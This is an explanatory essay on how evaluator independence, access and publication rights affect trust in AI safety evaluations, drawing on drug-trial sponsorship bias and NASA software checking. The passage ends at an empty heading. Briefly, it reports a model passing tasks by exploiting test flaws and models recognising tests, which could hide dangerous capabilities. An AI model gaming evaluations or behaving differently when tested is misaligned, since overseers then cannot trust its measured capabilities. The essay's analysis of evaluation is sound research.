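# Does organizational independence make AI safety evaluations more trustworthy?

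## What independence means for an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a test or structured review of whether an AI model, or the company running it, could cause serious harm. The company that builds the model, called the developer, does most of this work itself. Since 2023, several developers have also let outside organizations test their frontier (most capable) models and publish at least some of their findings. The reason, as in accounting and medicine, is that a company judging its own product has an interest in a good result, and anyone who knows this will discount the result.

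From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations earn state recognition as independent verifiers of AI systems, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) review these laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and observe that frontier developers still largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. An evaluator can be independent of the developer in some of these respects but not others, so judging how much independence adds to a finding's trustworthiness requires specifying which respects are meant.

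### What an evaluation produces

The most common type of evaluation is a capability test, in which the evaluator gives the model tasks from a dangerous field, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and counts how many it completes. The evaluator wants to learn the worst that a skilled user could get out of the model, so much of the work is elicitation, which means finding the tools, prompts and settings that bring out its strongest performance. These choices greatly affect the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would therefore have underestimated the model. Performance was still rising at the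 largest budget.

In a safeguard test, the evaluator plays the attacker and tries to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests, the filters on its output, and the monitoring of its use. A successful attack proves there is a weakness, but a failed one shows only that an attacker with that skill, software and budget did not get through.

Some evaluators run no tests and instead review the developer's risk report, in which the company argues that its model is safe enough to use or release. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, describes how reviewers trace the argument from test results to safety conclusion. They look for unstated assumptions, selective use of data, and cases where the developer has treated a failure to find danger as proof of safety. This can expose flaws in the argument that further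 testing would miss. But documents describe how a system should work, so a reviewer who only reads them learns little about how it behaves under stress. Partly for this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should examine the developer's internal systems directly, including how the company monitors the AI agents it uses for its own research.

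### Who carries it out

The developer's staff know the system best and can usually see all of it. A company can partly separate the people who check a system from those who build it by setting up an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers audit teams staffed by the company, hired from outside or drawn from both, and favours a mixture under an internal chief audit executive. External evaluators include commercial contractors, nonprofits such as METR, which specializes in testing AI agents, and government bodies such as the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives METR and the two government bodies as examples of outsiders that have had deeper access than usual, but notes that access generally still depends on the developer's discretion.

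Developers sometimes bring in outsiders for expertise rather than a second opinion. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders who check or repeat the developer's tests, who test the same safety claim with their own methods, or who supply expertise the developer lacks. A biologist who helps design a test, for example, may improve it considerably, but the public still gets only the developer's judgement.

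An evaluator's legal form does little to establish its independence. A nonprofit can work for an AI company as a contracted supplier, and a government office can depend on a company's goodwill to see a model before release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore treats independence as a property of the arrangement rather than of the evaluator alone. Its diagnostic questions include who defines the harms and tasks, who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, and whether the participants can publish, repeat and continue the work.

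### The kinds of independence

In 1993, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the Space Shuttle's software, including NASA's use of independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate organization checks that software meets its specification and does what its users need. The committee's chapter on IV&V, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, gives three dimensions of independence.

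**Technical independence** means that the evaluator chooses its own methods and tools, forms its own view of the problem, and uses people who had no part in building the system. The committee wanted this because a fresh viewpoint catches subtle errors that the developer's testing misses. It also wanted the evaluator to use separate tools, because an error in a shared tool can hide an error in the product from both teams. Where sharing was unavoidable, it wanted the evaluator to test the shared tool too. AI evaluators also face the problem of shared tools. OpenAI asks outside capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its software for running AI agents, because a bare interface can understate what the model can do. That probably makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the evaluator rely on the developer's software.

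**Managerial independence** means that the evaluator decides what to examine and when, and reports to someone other than the people it examines. The committee also wanted the evaluator to present its findings to the developers and their managers at the same time, which gives the developers no chance to soften the findings first.

**Financial independence** means that the people being evaluated do not control the evaluator's budget. If they did, they could divert the money before the work was finished, or threaten to. The committee found that a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial but not financial independence. It reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding.

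The word "embedded" has changed meaning since 1993, when embedded IV&V meant a team of the developer's own staff, under the same managers as the programmers. The committee considered such a team barely independent. In AI, an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer's organization with nearly the same access as an employee.

The three dimensions don't cover **access**, meaning the models, data, staff and internal records that an evaluator may examine. Presumably the committee could take it for granted, because NASA, the customer for Shuttle software, could demand the code from its contractors. An AI evaluator seldom has that power. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator can only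 send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model to see what it might do if others modified it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) likens black-box testing to biology without a microscope. Time can also be limited. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them the UK institute, had less than a week.

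**Publication rights** determine who decides which findings the public may see. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from complete silence, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report with the evidence. They would let a developer remove sensitive information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and would have the evaluator say whether a removal affects the conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings altogether, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause may persuade a reluctant company to allow a review, but it also lets the company withhold bad results.

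The terms OpenAI published in November 2025 show how an evaluator can have one of these freedoms and lack another. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams in its open-ended evaluations apply their own methods, and no payment depends on the result. The evaluators therefore had considerable technical independence and some protection from financial pressure, though OpenAI still offered to pay them. But the sample contract required them to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI said it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. Readers of the published reports still cannot know what an unpublished one might have contained.

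### Two senses of "trustworthy"

People who call an independent evaluation more trustworthy may mean that its finding is more likely to be true, or that outsiders have more reason to believe it. The January paper by Charnock and colleagues lists these separately among the benefits of wider access: more rigorous tests, with fewer missed dangers and false alarms, and greater confidence among governments, customers and the public.

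People can trust an evaluation more or less than its reliability warrants. A careful and honest team inside a developer may reach the right answer but have no way to show outsiders how carefully and honestly it worked. An evaluator with a good reputation and four days of black-box access may be trusted more than its evidence justifies. Announcing that an independent review took place, without giving its findings, carries the same risk because readers may assume the findings were favourable.

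Disclosure can partly make up for a lack of independence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. Readers who can check the work need to rely less on the evaluator's character. But much of the evidence in AI evaluations is confidential, and some of it would help an attacker. When evidence is withheld for these reasons, readers still have to consider who could have left something out.

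### A small calculation

Some arithmetic shows how access and the freedom to report combine. Let p be the chance, before anyone evaluates it, that an AI model is dangerous. Let s be the chance that the evaluator detects the danger if it is there, and r the chance that a detected danger gets reported to the public. Assume for now that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. A safe model then always receives a clean report, and a dangerous one receives a clean report unless the evaluator both finds the danger and reports it, which happens with probability sr. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is

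p(1 − sr) / (p(1 − sr) + 1 − p).

The values below are hypothetical. Suppose p is 10%, so 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. An insider with full access detects 80 of them (s = 0.8), but because of pressure within the company, only half of those findings are published (r = 0.5), so the public learns of 40. The other 60 dangerous models get clean reports, as do the 900 safe ones, so 6.3% of the models with clean reports (60 of 960) are dangerous.

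| Evaluator (illustrative values) | s | r | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | – | – | 10% |
| Insider | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.3% |
| Outsider with thin access | 0.3 | 1 | 7.2% |
| Independent evaluator with deep access | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.9% |

The outsider with thin access reports everything it finds, but it leaves the public with more remaining risk than the insider who suppresses half of its findings. Only the product of s and r matters, so this outsider would have to raise its detection rate from 0.3 to 0.4 to match the insider. The evaluator in the last row does best because both its s and its r are fairly high. It would lose that advantage if its contract let the developer block enough findings to bring r down to 0.5, since the remaining risk would then be 6.7%, slightly higher than the insider's.

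The same figures show how the two senses of "trustworthy" differ. The developer's managers hear everything their team finds, so when the team finds nothing, they can put the chance that the model is dangerous at 2.2% (the 20 dangerous models the team missed, out of the 920 in which it found nothing). For the public, reading a clean report on the same model, the chance is 6.3%. Now suppose that the team reports every danger it finds, but that outsiders cannot tell, and think it equally likely that the team always reports and that it never does. Their average value for r is then 0.5, which again gives 6.3%. Replacing the team with an equally able outside evaluator whose right to publish is publicly known would lower the public's figure to the managers' 2.2%, without making the finding itself more accurate.

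Two evaluators can do better than either alone. If the insider and the outsider with thin access both examine each model, and their failures are unrelated, they both miss 42 of the 100 dangerous models and the remaining risk is 4.5%. This is the strongest argument for technical independence, but it requires their failures to be unrelated. An outsider who borrows the developer's tests and tools will tend to miss what the developer missed, so the second report will add little.

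The calculation omits false alarms, among other things, but evaluators do overstate what models can do. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. False alarms matter most when danger is rare. If the evaluator with deep access also wrongly reported one safe model in ten as dangerous, it would report danger correctly 63 times and mistakenly 90 times, so only 41% of its reports of danger would be right.

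It also assumes that the evaluator looks in the right places, because s applies only to the dangers someone chose to test for. If the scope leaves out half of the dangerous cases, the risk after a clean report from the same evaluator rises from 3.9% to 7.1%, even if everything in the report is true. The choice of when to evaluate matters too. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who commission reviews case by case may do so more readily when they expect a good result. The reviews they don't commission would then be the informative ones.

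Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, also lowers s for every evaluator. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become better at this, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. When the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its abilities, the model still answered correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Contract and funding rules don't remove this problem, but access to the model's reasoning let Apollo see it.

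Finally, the calculation holds p fixed, which assumes that developers build a model the same way whether or not an outsider will examine it. But the US Air Force told the 1993 committee that, in its experience, the mere presence of a capable checking team gave developers a significant incentive to do better work. It had also found that the further a team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the programmers who had to act on them.

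## Drug trials: how sponsorship changes the reported results

The figures in that calculation are hypothetical, but researchers have real ones for drug trials. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an estimate that companies fund 70% of clinical trials. Governments and universities run many of the others, and companies also test rivals' drugs against their own, so different parties may pay for similar tests of the same drug. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies paid for by a product's maker to favour that product.

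Drug trials follow strict rules. In a randomized trial, chance decides whether each patient receives the drug or a comparator, which is either a placebo (a dummy pill) or another treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received what. AI evaluators have few conventions as firm as these, so whoever pays for an AI evaluation probably has more room to influence it than a drug company has to influence a trial.

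### How large the difference is

The main review of this evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical research. It includes 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

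The review gives its main results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. For example, *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* covers registered cardiovascular trials that had disclosed their results. Of the 55 trials with industry funding, 30 (55%) succeeded, meaning that the treatment did better than the comparator or at least not meaningfully worse. Of the 28 other trials, 7 (25%) succeeded. The risk ratio is 0.545/0.25, or about 2.2, so the industry-funded trials succeeded roughly twice as often. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few trials. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.3, which means, roughly, that the data are compatible with any true ratio in that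 range.

Cochrane's pooled figures for efficacy and conclusions are smaller but much more precise.

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
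| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. If the conclusions matched the results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. Another 19 papers compared the size of the drugs' effects but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine.

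The evidence on harms is very weak. The interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, so it is consistent with an effect in either direction. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, covering 48 papers, found sponsored studies less likely to report harms. The larger update did not confirm this. The harms figure is the most relevant one for AI safety evaluations, which look for harms, but it is also the least certain.

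An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin and colleagues, 2003), combined 18 comparisons and found an odds ratio of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) in favour of the sponsor's product. That looks far larger than Cochrane's risk ratio, but the two reviews disagree much less than these figures suggest, because odds ratios exaggerate the gap when success is common. In the cardiovascular example, industry-funded trials had 30 successes to 25 failures (odds of 1.2) and the others had 7 to 21 (odds of 0.33), so the odds ratio is 3.6 although the risk ratio is only 2.2. If 70% of independent studies favour the drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 90% of sponsored ones do, and the risk ratio is 1.29, close to Cochrane's. If only 50% of independent studies favour it, the risk ratio is 1.6. The 2003 review also included studies of cost-effectiveness.

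The same caution applies to larger numbers. The Pink Sheet's *Antipsychotic Trials Biased Towards Sponsor's Drug, Study Suggests* also mentions a study of 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. The article describes sponsored head-to-head trials as 20 times more likely to have results favouring the sponsor's drug, and 35 times more likely to reach a conclusion favouring it. One probability can be 20 times another only if the smaller is 5% or less, so these too are presumably odds ratios.

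Newer work hasn't replaced the Cochrane figures, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still relies on them. More recent samples show a similar gap. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), against 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both groups had some industry money, so this comparison probably understates the difference between industry-funded and fully independent trials.

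### What quality checks miss

In their Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks for risk of bias, and did better on blinding. The checks cover how the researchers randomized patients, whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment, whether the blinding was adequate, how many patients were lost to follow-up, and whether the researchers reported their outcomes selectively. The reviewers concluded that these checks could not explain the bias. In the 2003 review, 13 studies examined methods, and none found that industry-funded research was of poorer quality.

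A trial can pass these checks and still mislead, because they don't assess whether the design was a good one. For instance, they establish that patients were randomly assigned to two groups, but not that the second group received a sensible dose of the rival drug. Similarly, an AI developer could document its test procedure fully and let anyone repeat it, and readers still wouldn't know whether a different test would have revealed more.

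AI developers may run their safety evaluations less carefully than drug companies run their trials. A company that hopes to prove its drug works needs a careful trial, because poor measurement tends to hide a real benefit. A developer that hopes to show its model is safe has the opposite incentive, because weak elicitation makes the model look less capable and the report more reassuring. Drug companies have this incentive too when they test for side effects, where Cochrane's evidence is thinnest.

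### Where a sponsor can influence a trial

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the Cochrane reviewers think sponsors can influence a study through its question, design, conduct and data analysis, the choice of which results to report, and "spin" in the conclusions.

The choice of comparator and dose can bias a trial before it starts. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues studied trials that compared newer antipsychotics, drugs used mainly for schizophrenia, directly with one another. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two physicians who didn't know the sponsors to judge which drug came out ahead. The physicians picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%).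 The share was about the same among the peer-reviewed abstracts (19 of 21).

Eli Lilly and Janssen each funded trials comparing Lilly's olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone, and the results could not all be right. Olanzapine beat risperidone in all five trials that Lilly funded, while risperidone beat olanzapine in three of the four that Janssen funded, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*.

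Heres and colleagues looked through the full reports for possible reasons. Studies from the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses increase the risk of movement disorders without helping more. Yet rival companies' trials consistently used higher doses than Janssen's own, in some cases allowing 12 milligrams. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which excluded its most effective dose of 20. Some drugs also need a gradual dose increase, which puts them at a disadvantage in a short trial against a drug that starts at full strength. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients may already have tried it without success. A trial that admitted those patients would favour the newer drug.

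The abstract ratings are stronger evidence than this search for causes. The two authors who looked for flaws knew who had sponsored each trial, and they acknowledge that there is no proof the flaws changed the results. They describe most of the flaws as subtle. Each choice of dose may also have had a defensible reason, often the manufacturer's own package insert. The same difficulty arises in an AI evaluation when the token budget is too small for the model, because a small budget can be a reasonable way to save resources and still produce the result the developer wants.

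Researchers can also choose among outcomes after seeing the data. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better through luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real trials can offer the same choice. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, including 25 whose researchers had publicly named a main outcome in advance. Only 2 of those 25 showed a significant benefit on that outcome, but 12 showed one on some other cardiovascular measure.

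The clearest evidence on unpublished trials comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, with the matching journal articles. According to the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs' effects also looked 32% larger in the published articles than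 in the FDA's data.

The share of trials left unpublished varied by drug, which distorts comparisons between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. All the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials were published, but 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were not. A doctor using the published literature to choose between these drugs would therefore have compared nearly complete evidence on one with a favourable selection of the evidence on another.

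Sometimes a company publishes the trial but changes the analysis. In an update of the antidepressant study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) describe two trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA had judged negative. The company published them only together, in one article, and replaced the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out. With the new method, the combined result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the original method, they found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone would not have made the result significant. The article did give the separate negative results, but only on the fifth page of its results section.

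Finally, a paper's conclusions can be more favourable than its results justify. Cochrane's ratio of 0.83 measures this directly, and animal studies of statins provide an example. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies favoured the statin in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The interval for this difference, 0.99 to 1.60, just includes 1. The smaller effects in the industry-sponsored studies are perhaps not surprising, because companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials and need accurate results for that decision.

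### Whether the money causes the difference

Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their comparison can't establish this by itself, because nobody assigned sponsors to the drug trials at random, as researchers have done with auditors. Companies may fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, while public bodies take on less certain questions. Kaplan and Irvin raise this possibility about the heart trials they studied. If it were the whole explanation, sponsored trials could have better results without any bias.

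Oostrom's study addresses much of this objection by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac over the next decade and a half. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Since the drugs were the same, Wyeth's choice of which drug to test cannot explain the difference.

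She extended this comparison to 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. These trials had 1,215 arms, meaning groups of patients who received the same treatment. Her main equation, slightly simplified, is

y = α + β·Sponsor + γX + G + ε.

Here y is how well a drug did in a trial relative to the placebo or, if there was none, to the least effective arm. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer took part and 0 if it did not. X is the period of publication and the scale used to rate patients, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so it accounts for any lasting advantage one drug has over the other, such as Effexor over Prozac. β is then the difference between sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same pairing.

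In the trials of paroxetine against placebo that paroxetine's maker sponsored, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials of this pairing, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points. Oostrom could make this comparison for 42 combinations of drugs, and the effect was positive in 31 of them.

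Overall, a drug's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved (β = 0.17). The average advantage was 0.35, so the drug looked 49% more effective. It was also 10 percentage points more likely to do significantly better than the other arms (from a base of 24%) and 28 points more likely to come first in its trial (from 39%).

The objection about selection was partly right. Oostrom found that companies test drugs that are more effective and choose weaker comparators, so raw comparisons like Cochrane's mix the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship on trials of the same treatments. But a substantial effect of sponsorship remained after she accounted for these choices.

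Timing could explain part of the effect, because companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug that reached the market partly through lucky results should do worse later. Adjusting for the time since approval lowered the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. Oostrom also counted a drug as sponsored if a trial's authors had only disclosed a financial tie to its maker, and excluding those cases gave an effect of 0.15. The effect was larger when the alternative funder was another company (83%) than when it was a government or university (39%). That fits the causal reading, because a rival, unlike a public funder, has a reason to push the result the other way.

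Her evidence on how the effect arises is the most relevant to AI evaluation. Differences in dose, trial length, enrolment and patient characteristics explained only about 4% of the effect, although this estimate is very imprecise (−38% to 45%). Publication seemed to matter much more, as adding data from 77 unpublished trials reduced the effect by 20%. But most unpublished trials remain unavailable, and her data contained results for only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010. By her rough calculations, which depend on strong assumptions, the effect would fall by about half if each unpublished trial she found represented four that companies had run, and by about 90% if only one in four of all trials were known.

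If the larger estimates are right, the companies' trials were mostly sound, and the bias came from the companies deciding which ones the public saw. An evaluator's publication rights would then matter more than who employs it. A smaller study points in the same direction. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* found favourable results in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and publication rights, and in 63.3% of trials where it did not. It examined only 82 trials, so chance could account for the gap.

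Two differences between the studies may explain why Oostrom's figure for trial design is low even though Heres and colleagues found dosing problems. Three-quarters of Oostrom's data came from antidepressant trials, while Heres and colleagues studied antipsychotics. Her measures also can't detect some of the problems Heres and colleagues describe, because a trial's recorded dose doesn't show how quickly doctors raised it or whether patients had already failed to respond to the rival drug.

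Some studies have found no sponsorship effect. Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics alone did not differ significantly from zero, but it also did not differ significantly from the estimate for antidepressants. The 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues included 16 studies of how funding related to the results of trials and meta-analyses, and 13 found that results favoured the sponsors. One of the other three covered trials in five leading medical journals. The new treatment did better in 30 of 44 trials with only industry funding and 15 of 28 with only non-profit funding, not a significant difference. But the risk ratio is 1.27, the same as Cochrane's pooled figure, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence against a sponsorship effect.

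A more informative exception covered trials of HIV treatments that the US National Institutes of Health monitored, whether or not industry managed the data. Kaplan and Irvin's heart trials are similar, since a public institute funded them but companies often contributed. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 23 received some industry money or free drugs, and 21 of those found no significant benefit. In both cases companies were involved but did not have sole control. However, only two of the recent heart trials had no industry support, so there is hardly anything to compare these results with.

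### What has reduced the bias while companies still pay

Public funders could not easily take over all the drug companies' trials. SPIRIT 2025 cites a median cost of $21.4 million (£16.9 million) for a late-stage industry trial, whereas trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. Most reforms have therefore let companies keep funding trials but limited what they can hide.

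The best-known safeguard is trial registration. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public register and state its main outcome. Outsiders can then see that the trial exists, even if its results never appear, and check whether the published article reports the same outcome. The main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began requiring registration for publication. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post their results.

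Kaplan and Irvin found that 17 of the 30 large heart trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. The use of placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so tougher comparators don't explain the fall. Twelve of the later trials showed a benefit on some other measure, which researchers might have presented as the main outcome without registration. If none of those 12 was among the 2 successes, researchers could have reported a benefit in up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost the same share as before 2000.

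The evidence is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because these trials were publicly funded, if registration did cause the fall, it corrected a habit among researchers in general and not only among companies.

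Oostrom's results bear more directly on sponsorship. The advantage of sponsored drugs shrank significantly after the journals' 2005 registration rule, though other rules and attitudes were changing over the same period. The advantage was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but that difference was significant only at the looser 10% level, and only 12% of the trials in her sample had been registered.

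Registration also has limits. The cardiovascular trials in the example above were all registered, and the industry-funded ones still succeeded more than twice as often. A company can still choose a weak comparator, as long as it announces the choice. Publishing the full plan doesn't seem to remove the advantage either. Among the most-cited industry-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022, the results favoured the sponsor in 322 of 359 trials with an available protocol (90%) and in 42 of 50 without one (84%).

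Enforcement has been weak too. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the US law comply with it, and Turner and colleagues estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. Still, *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the share of completed registered trials with posted results rose from between 8.7% and 24.5% in earlier years to 36% for trials that began in 2007. The median delay before posting fell from 29 months for trials that began in 2007 to 10 months for those that began in 2020.

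Medicine also relies on disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to state who funded the trial and the funder's role in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Readers can then discount the result, and Oostrom mentions some evidence that doctors do. She estimates that if doctors and regulators did not already discount sponsored results, discounting them properly would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10% and prescriptions by 8–18%. But readers can't work out from disclosure how far to discount a particular trial, and it doesn't help with trials they never see.

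The FDA can see those trials. A company that wants approval for a new drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the protocols before the studies begin. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or quietly replace a trial's main outcome. The agency's reviewers also judge the data themselves. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* argues that the review process leaves companies less room to manipulate their analyses.

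In the comparison of 74 antidepressant trials, the journal articles and the FDA's reviews described trials from the same company programmes, so neither the funding nor the quality of the experiments can explain why the journals showed 94% of them as positive and the FDA only 51%. The difference came from who could see all the results and who chose what to report. For AI, this suggests that an evaluator could correct much of a developer's bias without running any tests of its own, if it had the right to see every internal evaluation, including the plans written beforehand, and to publish its own interpretation of them.

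The 2022 update suggests that the published record has improved. It covered 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) were published accurately, compared with 11% of the equivalent trials in the older group (4 of 37 by the update's count, which differs slightly from the original tally). This means that r, the chance in the earlier calculation that an unwelcome finding reaches the public, rose from about 0.1 to nearly 0.5. The published articles overstated the drugs' effects by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the overstatement disappeared, although that restriction also favours the more successful data.

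The improvement varied by drug. Every negative trial of the two newest drugs was published accurately, but five negative trials of vilazodone were never published. Turner and colleagues think the registration rules probably helped. They add that lawsuits and publicity around antidepressants might have caused much of the change anyway, and the sample is too small to separate these causes.

The FDA mainly reviews the trials that companies run to win approval. Companies keep testing drugs afterwards, partly to produce marketing material, and 86% of Oostrom's sample was published after approval. After the antipsychotic study came out, The Pink Sheet reported a proposal that regulators such as the FDA should also review the protocols of head-to-head trials, so that they could challenge an unfair dose before any patient received it.

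## NASA's independent software checking

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program, like the proposed review of trial protocols, is meant to catch problems early. Its staff examine the software for selected spacecraft while engineers are still writing it. The programme is technically and managerially independent of the projects it examines, and its separate budget makes it financially independent too. NASA has had some form of IV&V since 1988. Some of the evidence that IV&V improves software is strong, but there is surprisingly little of it.

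### Origins in the Shuttle programme

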